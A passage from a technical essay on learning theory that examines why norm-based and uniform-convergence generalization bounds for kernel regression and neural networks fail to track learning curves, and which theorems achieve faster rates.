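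A line proportional to 1/√N is a valid bound on the squared-error curve if the errors never exceed 1, because the squared error is then at most the absolute error, and any bound on the absolute error also bounds the squared error. The bound is loose, though, and theorems designed for squared error can reach a rate of 1/N.

Whether a 1/√N line looks too shallow or too steep depends on the loss. Between N = 1,000 and N = 3,500 the squared error falls with an exponent of 0.67 to 0.77, so the line looks too shallow. The root of the squared error has half that exponent, so the line looks too steep. A straight line fits neither curve, because both bend as the kernel moves from one group of modes to the next. At least up to about 3,000 examples, the bound appears to decay too slowly because of the mismatch of losses. Beyond that, it does decay too slowly for both losses.

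The line in the plot also omits the constant calculated above. With it, the line would pass through 35 at N = 1,000, nearly a hundred times the squared error there.

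## Why the complexity term grows on real data

Q grows without limit as the training set grows, both for the target |w·x| and for image labels. The bound √(2Q/N) would fall as 1/√N if Q stayed bounded. If Q grows as N^q, the bound scales as N^((q−1)/2), so it falls as N^(−0.25) when q is 0.5, stays level when q is 1 and rises when q is above 1.

### Power laws for the kernel and the target

Suppose the kernel's modes are ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest, the eigenvalue of mode k is proportional to k^(−b), and the target's squared coefficient in that mode is proportional to k^(−a). Both exponents must exceed 1 because the eigenvalues sum to the average of K(x,x), the squared coefficients sum to the target's mean square, and both sums are finite. The target's squared norm is proportional to the sum of k^(b−a) over all modes, which is finite only if a is greater than b + 1.

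When a is smaller, the growth of Q depends on how many modes the kernel can learn from N examples. As before, the kernel learns a share λ/(λ + κ) of each mode. Without label noise, the unlearned modes determine the cut-off κ, which is the value at which the shares of all modes add up to N. Roughly the first N modes have eigenvalues above κ, so κ is of order N^(−b).

The complexity term Q is the sum over modes k of gₖ²/(λₖ + κ), where gₖ is the target's coefficient in mode k and λₖ is the mode's eigenvalue. Up to mode N, λₖ dominates the denominator, so each term is about k^(b−a) and these terms sum to about N^(1+b−a). Past mode N, κ dominates, so each term is about N^b·k^(−a) and these terms sum to about N^b·N^(1−a), the same power of N. Q therefore grows as N^(1+b−a) whenever a is below b + 1, and the bound changes as N^((b−a)/2).

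The squared error also has two parts. The first comes from the modes past N, which are mostly unlearned and whose squared coefficients add up to about N^(1−a). The second comes from the modes below N. For each such mode k, the kernel misses a fraction of about κ/λₖ, or (k/N)^b, of the coefficient. Squaring the missed amounts and adding them gives N^(−2b) times the sum of k^(2b−a). If a − 1 is below 2b, the later terms dominate this sum, and the squared error falls as N^(−(a−1)), the same rate as the first part. If a − 1 is above 2b, the first few modes dominate and the error falls as N^(−2b), however smooth the target is. Spigler and colleagues derive the same two parts, and *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) describes the same limit on the rate.

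For a target with b = 2 and a = 2.5, Q grows as N^0.5, so the bound falls as N^(−0.25) while the root of the squared error falls as N^(−0.75). For a target with b = 2 and a = 1.5, Q grows as N^1.5, so the bound rises as N^0.25 while the root of the squared error falls as N^(−0.25).

The values in the table are for eigenvalues of exactly k^(−2) and squared coefficients of exactly k^(−a), with the bound in the form 2√(K(x,x)·Q/N). The errors come from a formula that *More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) takes from earlier work. The formula multiplies the error described above by a factor for the scatter between training sets, and this factor is 2 when b = 2.

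| N | Bound, a = 2.5 | Root error, a = 2.5 | Bound, a = 1.5 | Root error, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.03 | 0.047 | 8.6 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.34 | 0.0015 | 27 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11 | 0.00005 | 86 | 0.065 |

The ratio of the bound to the root error grows as √N for both targets, and in general as N^((b−1)/2), whatever the value of a. As on the 50-dimensional sphere, this happens because the bound contains all of K(x,x) at every N, while the error depends on the part of the kernel not yet learned. That part is the sum of the eigenvalues past mode N, which shrinks as N^(−(b−1)).

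In both examples, the norm of the fitted function rises as its error falls. Eliminating N from the two power laws gives a squared error that falls as Q^(−3) for the first target and Q^(−1/3) for the second. *The φ Curve* (2025) derives relations of this kind between norm and test error for random-feature models, which are linear models on randomly chosen features.

### When Q stays bounded

Q stays bounded only if a > b + 1. Since b > 1, the noise-free squared error must then fall faster than 1/N. A bound that falls as 1/√N therefore applies only to tasks on which the root error falls faster than 1/√N.

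Targets with a bounded Q are also very smooth. Spigler and colleagues considered targets drawn at random from a Gaussian process and showed that such a target needs about d/2 derivatives to have a finite norm, where d is the dimension of the data. To estimate d for images, they measured how fast the distance between nearest neighbours shrinks as N grows. The result was about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10, so the targets would need at least 7 and 17 derivatives. Class labels jump from −1 to +1. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, point out that a function with jumps never has a finite norm under a smooth kernel. (If a gap separates the two classes, though, a smooth function can still match every label.)

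A valid bound cannot drop below the error it bounds. This argument, applied earlier to the photographs of dogs and horses, also explains the growth of Q, without assuming power laws for the kernel. If the error falls as N^(−β) with β below 1/2, the other terms in the two-layer bound eventually become smaller than the error, because they fall almost as fast as 1/√N. The term √(2Q/N) then has to make up the difference, so Q must grow at least as fast as N^(1−2β).

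On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the squared error of the kernels measured earlier fell with exponents of 0.4 and 0.1, so the root error fell with exponents of 0.2 and 0.05. Q must then grow at least as fast as N^0.6 and N^0.9. If these curves continue, no bound of the form "constant divided by √N" can be valid for these kernels and labels. The curves could still become steeper at sample sizes nobody has measured.

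How far Q exceeds this minimum depends on the kernel. Under the power laws, the minimum grows as N^(2−a) and Q grows as N^(1+b−a), so Q exceeds the minimum by a factor of N^(b−1). This factor is small for the Laplace kernel, whose eigenvalues fall with b = 1 + 1/d. Spigler and colleagues measured a as 1.36 on MNIST and 1.07 on CIFAR-10. With these values, and with d set to 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10, Q grows as N^0.71 on MNIST and N^0.96 on CIFAR-10. The bound then falls as N^(−0.15) on MNIST, nearly as fast as the predicted root error, which falls as N^(−0.18). On CIFAR-10 the bound falls as N^(−0.02), so ten times more data lowers it by only 5 per cent.

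The Gaussian and Laplace kernels had about the same learning-curve exponents on these images. But the Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power of k, so according to the formula its Q grows faster than any power of N. Kernels with nearly parallel learning curves can therefore have bounds with very different slopes.

### Exponents measured on image networks

Wei and colleagues measured both exponents for tangent kernels of residual networks, a common type of deep image classifier, with 18 to 101 layers. They computed the kernels from each network's gradients, either at random initialisation or after pretraining on ImageNet. The pretrained kernels predicted well. On CIFAR-10, regression with one of them had an error rate of 6.7 per cent, compared with 4.3 per cent for training the whole network.

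They estimated b from how the trace of the inverse kernel matrix grows with N, and a from how yᵀ(K + ρI)⁻¹y, a version of Q with a ridge, grows with N. The last two columns below follow from their figures. The errors come from regression with the best ridge at each N.

| Network and images | b | a | √(Q/N) rises as | Measured root error falls as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, random start | 1.66 | 1.20 | N^0.23 | N^(−0.08) |
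| Fashion-MNIST, pretrained | 1.35 | 1.20 | N^0.07 | N^(−0.09) |
| CIFAR-10, random start | 1.54 | 1.07 | N^0.23 | N^(−0.03) |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 1.27 | 1.18 | N^0.04 | N^(−0.08) |
| CIFAR-100, random start | 1.48 | 1.02 | N^0.23 | N^(−0.01) |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 1.26 | 1.13 | N^0.06 | N^(−0.06) |

In every row b is larger than a, so the bound rises with N. The exponents also predict the learning curves well, with a − 1 within 0.03 of the measured exponent of the squared error in all six cases. Pretraining slows the growth of Q mainly by making the eigenvalues fall more slowly, which lowers b. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it also makes the target's coefficients fall faster, which raises a. This slows the growth of Q a little further and makes the learning curve steeper.

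Wei and colleagues also plotted √(Q/N) directly for the randomly initialised network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. It rose with N while the test error fell and the training error stayed at 0. A ridge reduces the norm, but even with the best ridge at each N, the norm divided by √N grew on all four datasets they tested, with exponents between 0.04 and 0.19. Across many combinations of N and ridge, the correlation between this ratio and the test error was between −0.48 and −0.79.

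In experiments by Arora and colleagues at a fixed N, the leading term rose and fell with the test error. The term can therefore rank sets of labels correctly but training-set sizes in the wrong order.

### Label noise

Label noise makes Q grow even if the underlying target has a small norm. Wei and colleagues explain this by treating the noise as part of the target. They add a coordinate to each input, equal to √t times the noise in its label, and give that coordinate a weight of 1/√t, so the labels become an exact linear function of the inputs. The extra weight adds 1/t to the target's squared norm. As t shrinks to 0, regression on these inputs becomes ordinary regression with noisy labels, so noisy labels are equivalent to a noiseless target with an infinite norm.

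In the two-layer theorem, label noise also keeps the bound from shrinking to zero as N grows. Independent noise with standard deviation σ adds σ² times the trace of H⁻¹, which is at least 2σ²N, to the average of Q. The N cancels in √(2Q/N), so the root mean square of this term is at least 2σ at every N. If 5 per cent of the labels are flipped at random, σ is 0.44 and the minimum is 0.87, the value calculated earlier for 10 per cent random labels.

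The leading term usually rises above this floor as N grows. Wei and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption from random matrix theory, that the trace divided by N grows as N^(b−1), because fitting the noise in more labels requires modes with smaller eigenvalues. The noise part of the bound therefore grows as N^((b−1)/2). For their image kernels, b is between 1.2 and 1.66, so this exponent is between 0.1 and 0.33.

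The complexity term can grow even when training stops before the network fits the labels exactly. Wang, Sonthalia and Hu (2024), in *Near-Interpolators*, proved that in linear regression with training error at a fixed level below the noise variance, the squared norm of the solution grows at least as fast as N^b, where b > 1. A bound that depends on the squared norm divided by N therefore goes to infinity, while the test error approaches a finite limit.

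That limit can be close to the best possible error. When there are many more features than examples, their formula gives a squared error of bσ² for a nearly exact fit, compared with σ² for a predictor equal to the target function. For b = 1.5, fitting the noise raises the error by 50%, however large N is, while √(Q/N) grows as N^0.25.

Belkin and colleagues had observed the same contrast in experiments with Gaussian kernels. They generated points in 50 dimensions from two classes that a flat boundary separates almost perfectly. Randomising 1 per cent of the labels raised the norm of the fitted function more than tenfold, but the test error stayed at about 1 per cent, which they give as the lowest possible. When they moved the classes closer together, so that even the best classifier would mislabel 15.9 per cent of points, adding label noise hardly changed the norm. They saw the same pattern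 on real data. One per cent label noise raised the norm considerably on MNIST, whose labels are nearly free of errors, while 10 per cent made little difference on TIMIT, a speech dataset whose labels are much harder to predict.

The norms also grew quickly with N, and Belkin and colleagues proved a lower limit on this growth, again using the consistency argument. A function that fits noisy labels exactly has zero training loss but positive test loss. A uniform bound can hold despite this gap only if the class of functions with norm up to R is flexible enough. For a Gaussian kernel, flexibility grows only as a power of log R, so R must be at least A·exp(B·N^(1/d)) for some constants A and B.

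This limit eventually exceeds every power of N, but in high dimensions it does so only at very large N. For d = 50, N^(1/d) is 1.20 at 10,000 examples and 1.32 at a million. At realistic sample sizes, the measured norms are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem.

In the random-feature model of *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* (2021), the norm needed to fit the training set grows in proportion to the number of examples when there is noise, but stays finite without noise, however many examples there are.

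When labels are very noisy, a useful bound must fall within a narrow range. Belkin and colleagues randomised up to 80 per cent of the MNIST labels and found that kernels fitted to them still did much better than guessing. At 80 per cent, the best possible classifier is wrong on 72 per cent of the noisy labels and guessing is wrong on 90 per cent, so a useful bound must lie between these figures. The training error is 0 at every noise level, so the complexity term alone must fall in this range. *Fit without fear* (2021) argues that it is hard to see how any such term could reflect the noise level. Q does vary with the noise, because it depends on the labels, but it is too large. With two classes and 80 per cent random labels, the best classifier has an error of 40 per cent, while the leading term is at least 1.96.

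### Norm-based bounds for trained networks

The growth also appears in bounds for ordinary finite networks, where Q is not defined. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested two published bounds that depend on the size of the trained weights. These are not the kernel theorems of the earlier sections. They cover networks of any width and require the weights after training. Both multiply two quantities and divide the result by √N:

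- the product of the layers' spectral norms, where a layer's spectral norm is the most its weight matrix can stretch a vector
- the distance of the weights from their starting values, measured relative to those spectral norms.

Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST. They used a learning rate of 0.1, updated the weights on one example at a time, and stopped when the network classified 99 per cent of the training examples correctly by a margin of at least 10. This stopping rule kept training comparable across values of N.

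The test error fell as N^(−0.43), but both bounds grew as N^0.68. The distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as N^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew about as fast as N. If the growth of the product is spread evenly over five layers, each spectral norm grows as N^0.2, and so does the distance relative to the spectral norm. The bound then grows as N^(1 + 0.2 − 0.5) = N^0.7, close to the measured rate.

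The training labels had no added noise, so noise is unlikely to be the main cause of the growth. Pairs of networks trained from the same initial weights ended further apart as N grew, whether they were trained on separate samples or on the same sample in different orders. Networks on the straight line between the two sets of final weights had the same test error as the trained pair. The norm-based bounds therefore include differences between networks that have no effect on the test error.

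The result depends on the set-up:

| Network and training | Bounds change as | Test error falls as | Growth of their ratio per tenfold increase in N |
|---|---|---|---|
| depth 5, width 1,024, one example per step | N^0.68 | N^(−0.43) | 13 times |
| one hidden layer of 50,000 neurons | N^(−0.066) | N^(−0.35) | 1.9 times |
| 32 examples per step | N^(−0.23) | N^(−0.44) | 1.6 times |

Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that the bounds do better with larger batches because the updates are less noisy. At a fixed N of 16,384, smaller batches raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude and slightly lowered the test error. The bounds still grew with N at other widths, as N^0.94 at width 128 and N^0.79 at width 2,000. Using the median margin on the training set, which itself grows with N, slowed the growth to N^0.48. But this choice counts half of the training examples as errors, so the bound is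 at least 0.5 before adding the term that depends on the norms.

Nagarajan and Kolter also trained networks with squared error, the loss assumed in the kernel theorems, until its average on the training set was 0.05. The distance from initialisation grew as about N^0.35 and the test loss fell as N^(−0.38). In the kernel regime this distance is √Q, so the Laplace-kernel estimate for MNIST, in which Q grows as N^0.71, also gives a distance that grows as about N^0.35. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the two experiments used different models and labels. Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the growth of the bounds to uniform convergence itself, and support this with a theorem about the best bound it can give.

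## Whether any uniform bound can follow the curve

The norm-based bounds of the previous section grow with N because the norms do. Choosing a smaller class of functions than the set with bounded norm does not always give a useful bound, because Nagarajan and Kolter proved that on some tasks even the best uniform bound stays near 1 while the test error is close to 0.

### The smallest possible class

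The smallest class that a uniform bound can use contains only the functions that the training algorithm outputs. The theorist may also discard a share δ of all possible training sets as unrepresentative, choosing them to make the largest remaining gap between training and test error as small as possible. Nagarajan and Kolter call this gap the tightest algorithm-dependent bound. It is the largest gap over all pairings of an output function with a remaining training set, including sets on which the algorithm did not train that function.

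Their example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√N. The noise coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 32/D, so the noise part has squared length about 32. The classifier's weights start at zero, and it takes one gradient step of size 1 on each training example, so its final weight vector is the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the training set.

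The table gives its output multiplied by the correct label, so a positive number is a correct answer. It assumes D = 1,000N.

| Input | Signal part | Noise part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| training example | 4 | 32 ± 1 | 36 |
| new example | 4 | 0 ± 1 | 4 |
| training example with its noise coordinates negated | 4 | −32 ± 1 | −28 |

A new example's noise is almost orthogonal to the noise stored in the weights, so it rarely outweighs the signal, and the test error is about 0.004 per cent. But if we negate the noise in every training example, the classifier gets all N wrong.

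A Gaussian is symmetric, so the flipped training set is as probable as the original. Discarding a share δ of training sets therefore removes each of the two with probability at most δ, and if δ is at most 1/4, both remain with probability at least 1/2. For large D, almost every training set gives a classifier that has test error below ε but misclassifies every point in the flipped copy. Some training set must therefore meet all these conditions, and its classifier has a gap of at least 1 − ε between its test error and its error on the flipped copy. The theorem holds when D is at least of order N·ln(N/δ) and N·ln(1/ε).

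With the linear kernel K(x, x′) = x·x′, the kernel matrix satisfies Ky ≈ 36y, so this classifier is about 36 times the kernel predictor k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y, and Q is about N/36. The kernel bound 2√(K(x,x)·Q/N) is therefore about 1.9 at every N.

### Spheres, and what the theorem covers

In the linear example, the signal gets weaker and the noise coordinates multiply as N grows, so the task changes and there is no learning curve in the usual sense. Nagarajan and Kolter also tested a fixed task, which was to classify points by which of two spheres they lie on, with radii 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons on about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. The test error fell as N^(−0.5). They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all the moved points at every N, so any two-sided uniform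 bound would have stayed near 1 along the whole curve.

Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann proved in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) that the tangent kernel fails in the same way, but only up to a certain N. If the only bias is at the output, the kernel predictor has the form f(x) = ‖x‖·g + b, where g depends on the direction of x and b is a constant. An inner training point has f = 1, so g = 1 − b in that direction. On the outer sphere in the same direction, the output is 1.1(1 − b) + b = 1.1 − 0.1b, which has the wrong sign unless b exceeds 11. When an outer training point is moved to the inner sphere, the output has the right sign only if b exceeds 10.

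New points can still be classified correctly. If b = 5, g is −4 at inner training points and about −5.5 at outer ones. In a new direction, g is roughly the average, −4.7, so the output has the correct sign on both spheres, about 0.3 on the inner one and −0.2 on the outer one.

As N grows, b rises towards 21, so the failure eventually disappears. In experiments in 100 dimensions, accuracy on the moved points jumped from 0 to 100 per cent at the predicted sample sizes. A larger output bias had the same effect at a fixed N, including in a finite network of width 1,000. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from this dataset, where only the length of an input matters, and does not carry over directly to others. But their result removes only one bad training set, so it does not prove that a uniform bound works at larger N.

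The impossibility theorem also covers only particular distributions and training without explicit regularisation, and every function in its class has a small test error. Some accounts give it a wider scope. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026), for example, presents it as proof that every uniform bound over a fixed set is vacuous in deep learning, on the grounds that such sets contain models that memorise noise.

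The failure also concerns two-sided bounds, which limit the gap between training and test error in both directions. On the flipped set, training error is far above test error, which a one-sided guarantee allows because it only limits how far test error can exceed training error. The Rademacher bound used for kernels appears to be one-sided, but its random signs are symmetric, so the same expression also limits the gap in the other direction and cannot be smaller than the two-sided gap. Nagarajan and Kolter extend the failure to PAC-Bayes bounds.

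If we count only test error in excess of training error, the tightest bound in their example is at most ε, because no function in the class has a test error above ε. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) also points out that a result of this type is impossible for one-sided bounds. However, a theorist would already need to know the test errors to use the ε bound.

*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) studies linear classification with many more dimensions than examples. It considers bounds of the form G/γᵖ, where γ is the margin of a classifier with norm 1. If such a bound is valid for both a distribution and a transformed copy of it, then with probability close to 1/2 it exceeds a fixed constant, even for the max-margin classifier. The kernel bound has this form with p = 1, because a function that fits labels of ±1 with squared norm Q has a normalised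 margin of 1/√Q.

### Bounds that depend only on the fitted function

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, objected that the flipped-set argument only rules out tools for proving that a predictor is bad. They proved a different limit for least-norm linear regression, which is kernel regression without a ridge. Their theorem covers any bound on the excess squared error, the error above the lowest possible, that meets three conditions:

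- It depends only on the fitted function, N and δ.
- It holds for every distribution whose inputs and labels jointly have tails no heavier than a Gaussian with variance 1.
- Increasing N by up to a factor of two, with the function fixed, raises it by at most a constant factor.

For any such bound there are distributions with Gaussian inputs, one for each N, on which the excess error is at most of order 1/√N with probability 1 − δ. Yet on these distributions the bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2 for most values of N.

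The proof compares two sources of data. The first draws inputs from a fixed pool of points and adds new noise to the label each time. If the pool has N points and the sample has N examples, about 37 per cent of the pool appears in the sample exactly once. At those points the fitted function reproduces one noisy label, which adds the noise variance σ² to the error on a fresh label. The excess error is therefore at least about 0.37σ².

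Merging repeated inputs and averaging their labels leaves the fitted function unchanged and reduces the sample to about 0.63N examples. The merged sample has the same distribution as one from a second source with continuous Gaussian inputs, which never repeat. The proof uses a random sample size to make this match exact. The fitted function is nearly optimal on the second source. The bound must be large for the first source, and by the third condition it must also be large for the second, because the function is the same and the sample sizes differ by less than a factor of two.

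Q is the squared norm of the fitted function, so a bound of the form "constant times √(Q/N)" meets the first and third conditions. Bounds that use more information can avoid this limit. In the first source, repeated inputs have different labels, so no function fits them all and the training error is about 0.37σ². In the second source, the training error is 0. A bound that includes the training error can therefore be large for the first source and small for the second. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) generalises the limit by showing that, for overparameterised models, no bound is tight on every task without assumptions about the algorithm or the distribution.

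### Bounding a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied to Nagarajan and Kolter by applying uniform convergence to a different function. They choose a surrogate close to the trained predictor and split the gap between test and training error into three parts:

1. the test error of the predictor minus that of the surrogate
2. the surrogate's test error minus its training error
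3. the surrogate's training error minus that of the predictor.

Only the second part needs uniform convergence. For least-norm regression, the surrogate is the function that the same algorithm would fit to labels without noise. Negrea and colleagues proved that two-sided uniform convergence fails for the original predictor, with a gap of more than 1.5 times the noise variance. But they also proved that the surrogate's gap shrinks to zero under conditions on the eigenvalues taken from earlier work. The first part vanishes under the same conditions and the third tends to σ², so the test error tends to the best possible value.

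They also built a classifier that resembles the flipped-set example. Each input is a string of bits, and its label is whether at most half the bits are 1. The classifier is wrong only on inputs whose complements are in the training set. With 100 bits and 10,000 examples, its test error is below 10⁻²⁶, but a two-sided uniform bound is almost 1. The surrogate averages over classifiers trained with the first k bits of every example redrawn at random. With k = 30, their bound on the original classifier's gap is about 0.00013.

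The method needs a good surrogate and a separate proof that the predictor is close to it. For the linear classifier above, the natural surrogate uses only the signal coordinates and makes no mistakes. The first part is then the entire test error of 0.004 per cent, which we have to calculate directly, so uniform convergence contributes almost nothing.

### Bounds over interpolating functions only

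A second reply keeps the original predictor but compares it only with other interpolators, which are functions that fit the training set exactly. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) examines linear regression with a few useful features and many useless ones. Norm-based uniform bounds show no learning there, and no two-sided uniform bound shows that the error approaches the noise level, but a bound over low-norm interpolators does. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* later proved the 2020 paper's conjecture that ordinary one-sided uniform convergence also fails in this setting if at least one feature is useful.

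Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the positive result to linear regression with any Gaussian inputs. With high probability, every interpolator with norm at most B has a squared error of at most

(1 + γ)·B²·T/N,

where T is the sum of the input covariance's eigenvalues after leaving out the largest k, and γ is small if k is much smaller than N and the remaining eigenvalues are spread over many directions. The leading constant is 1, which matters because even a factor of two would prevent the bound from reaching the noise level.

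They also bounded the smallest norm that fits the labels by about ‖w*‖ + σ√(N/T), where w* is the true weight vector. Substituting this for B gives an error of at most (σ + ‖w*‖√(T/N))², apart from factors that tend to 1. With ‖w*‖ = 1, σ = 0.5, T = 1 and N = 10,000, the bound is 0.260, and the noise variance is 0.25. The result requires that k/N tends to 0 and that N is much smaller than the effective number of remaining directions, which is T² divided by the sum of their squared eigenvalues.

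### Slopes for kernels with power-law eigenvalues

The kernel bound √(2Q/N) is vulnerable to both impossibility results because it is in effect two-sided and its main term depends only on the fitted function and N. But neither result rules out a one-sided bound that covers only interpolators and uses the kernel's eigenvalues, as the bound of Koehler and colleagues does.

We can test the slope of the bound Q·T/N on the power laws from the previous section, with eigenvalues k^(−b), squared target coefficients k^(−a) and no label noise. If the number of omitted modes is a fixed small fraction of N, T falls as N^(−(b−1)). When a is below b + 1, Q grows as N^(1+b−a). The bound therefore falls as N^(−(a−1)), the same rate as the squared error. Replacing K(x,x) in the older bound with T corrects the slope.

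The table uses b = 2, a = 2.5, a failure probability of 5 per cent and the full form of the theorem with its proved constant of 66. It leaves out the first N/10,000 modes.

| N | 2√(K(x,x)·Q/N) | Interpolator bound, square root | Root error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.11 | 0.0077 | 0.000047 |
| 100 million | 0.034 | 0.00018 | 0.0000015 |

The interpolator bound is still more than 100 times the error, but that ratio does not grow with N, unlike the older bound's.

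The slopes differ again for smooth targets. When a exceeds b + 1, Q stays bounded and the interpolator bound falls as N^(−b), while the squared error can fall as fast as N^(−2b). *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* reports the same factor of two between exponents for a linear target in the kernel limit. Without noise, the ordinary uniform bound falls as N^(−1/2), the interpolator bound as N^(−1) and the squared error as N^(−2). With noise, the ordinary bound grows as N^(1/2), the interpolator bound exceeds the noise level by a constant, and the excess error falls as N^(−1). Koehler and colleagues attribute that constant to the class of functions, which includes those with norms up to a fixed multiple r of the smallest norm, and would expect an error of r²σ² for such a class.

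Noise is a bigger problem for power-law kernels. The number of effective directions beyond mode k is only proportional to k, so it cannot be much larger than N while k is much smaller than N. The conditions for reaching the noise level therefore fail for every b above 1. With b = 2 and the constants above, the bound levels off at about 7,000σ², while the true error is 2σ².

All six image kernels in the previous section have a below b + 1, so for noiseless labels this bound would have the right slope if the theorem applied to them. The proof requires Gaussian features, and the features of an image kernel are not Gaussian. Koehler and colleagues expect a version of the theorem to hold for other data, but they leave that and the extension to deep networks open.

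## Theorems with faster rates than one over root N

The bound of Koehler and colleagues has the right slope because it uses the kernel's eigenvalues. Other theorems also give bounds that fall faster than 1/√N, and each depends on an extra assumption about the loss, the labels or the target.

### Smooth losses

The standard Rademacher bound multiplies the flexibility of a class by the steepness of the loss. Suppose the slope of the loss never exceeds D, and let L* be the lowest test loss in the class. The function with the lowest training loss then has an average test loss of at most

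L* + 2D·Rad,

where Rad is the Rademacher complexity, which shrinks as 1/√N.

Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss*, improved this rate for smooth losses. A loss is H-smooth if its slope changes by at most H times the change in the output. For squared error, H is 2. A smooth loss that never goes below 0 can't be steep where it is small, because it would cross 0 before it had room to flatten out. The exact statement is

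slope ≤ √(4H · loss).

If the fitted function has test loss L, the slope that matters is therefore about √(4HL). Putting this in place of D gives L ≤ L* + 4√(HL)·Rad. When some function in the class fits perfectly, L* is 0, and dividing by √L gives √L ≤ 4√H·Rad. Squaring both sides gives

L ≤ 16H·Rad²,

which shrinks as 1/N.

This argument is only a heuristic, because the class also contains functions with large losses and steep slopes. The proof deals with them by restricting the class to functions whose training loss is at most r. It shows that the complexity of the restricted class shrinks as √r, then finds the value of r at which the bound is consistent. This adds a factor of ln³(64N) and a large constant. Multiplying the constants from each step of the proof gives about 290,000, which is higher than the limit of 100,000 in the theorem's statement.

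For the earlier linear target in 50 dimensions, Q is at most 4, so Rad is at most √(2/N) and the heuristic bound is 64/N. Always predicting 0 gives a squared error of 0.02, so the heuristic bound becomes informative at N = 3,200 and the proved bound at about 2 trillion examples.

Srebro and colleagues avoid the logarithms and the large constant with a different algorithm, which updates a linear model on one example at a time and averages the weights over the whole pass. For the same target and kernel, its expected squared error is at most 8/N, a bound that becomes informative at N = 400.

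The square root of the 8/N bound on squared error equals the leading term of the two-layer bound on absolute error for this target. For regression without noise, the 1/N rate is therefore the earlier 1/√N rate stated for squared error instead of absolute error. For classification, the 1/N rate is a real improvement, because with labels of +1 and −1 every mistake has a squared error of at least 1. A 1/N bound on squared error is then also a 1/N bound on the fraction of mistakes.

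For a class just large enough to fit the labels, the new bound is of order Q/N, so it falls only if Q grows more slowly than N. With the Laplace-kernel estimates from the section on Q, it falls as N^(−0.29) on MNIST, close to the N^(−0.36) rate of the predicted squared error. For the tangent kernels that Wei and colleagues measured on images, Q grows faster than N, so Q/N rises with N, twice as steeply as √(Q/N) on a log–log plot.

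Label noise brings back the 1/√N rate by making L* positive. The one-pass bound on the error above L* becomes 8/N + 2√(2L*/N), and with a noise variance of 0.01, the second term is larger once N exceeds 800. Srebro and colleagues show that no faster rate is possible for all functions of bounded norm. Their example has √N/σ equally likely, orthogonal inputs, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Each input appears about σ√N times in the training set, so averaging its labels leaves a squared error of σ²/(σ√N) = σ/√N.

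They also show that the smoothness is necessary, using an example with 2N equally common, orthogonal inputs whose labels are 1/√N with random signs. At least half of the inputs never appear in the training set, and any guess at their labels has an average absolute error of at least 1/√N. The average absolute error over all inputs is therefore at least 1/(2√N), even though a linear function of bounded norm fits every label.

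### A margin and one pass of training

Ji and Telgarsky proved a 1/N rate for classification with a margin γ, using stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once. After N examples, the error is at most about 1/(γ²N), ignoring logarithms. This error is the fraction of mistakes on new data, averaged over the networks produced during the pass. Their bound for gradient descent, described earlier, falls as 1/√N.

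The proof compares the networks with fixed weights V that separate the classes. V lies at a distance λ from the start, and λ is of order 1/γ up to logarithms. With a constant step size η of at most 1, the losses over the pass satisfy

η · Σ lossᵢ(Wᵢ) ≤ λ² + 2η · Σ lossᵢ(V),

where Wᵢ are the weights just before example i, and the network in lossᵢ(V) is linearised at Wᵢ. Cao and Gu used a similar sum, but they bounded every squared step length by a constant, so they needed small steps and got 1/√N. Ji and Telgarsky use a property of the logistic loss, whose slope is never larger than the loss itself. The steps shrink as the network improves, and the left-hand side absorbs them. The total loss over the pass is then about λ², however many examples it contains, and the average is about λ²/N.

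Converting training losses into test error usually adds a term of order 1/√N. Ji and Telgarsky avoid it with an inequality that accounts for variance. A quantity between 0 and 1 with a small mean also has a small variance, so its average fluctuates less. Summed over the training pass, the quantity's value on new data is at most 4 times its value on the training examples, plus 4 ln(1/δ).

With γ = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and the constants from their lemmas, the one-pass bound falls below 1 at about 2 million examples, compared with 450 million for their gradient descent bound. The smooth-loss theorem also gives a 1/N rate for gradient descent, but it requires 1/(γ⁴ε) examples and its constants are large.

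The dependence on γ is the best possible in at least one case. For the noisy XOR task in d dimensions, the margin is at least 1/(60d), so the infinitely wide kernel needs about d² examples. Earlier work proved that every classifier based on this kernel needs that many.

The assumption is strong because the margin has to hold on almost every possible input. It fails if even one input can have either label. With random labels, γ² is at most 1/(20N) with probability 0.9, so 1/(γ²N) is at least 20 at every N.

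If a margin of this kind held for the photographs of dogs and horses, the kernel's error would eventually fall about as fast as 1/N. The measured exponent was 0.213, so either the kernel has no such margin on these photographs, or its error starts to fall this fast only at values of N larger than those measured.

### Regression with noisy labels

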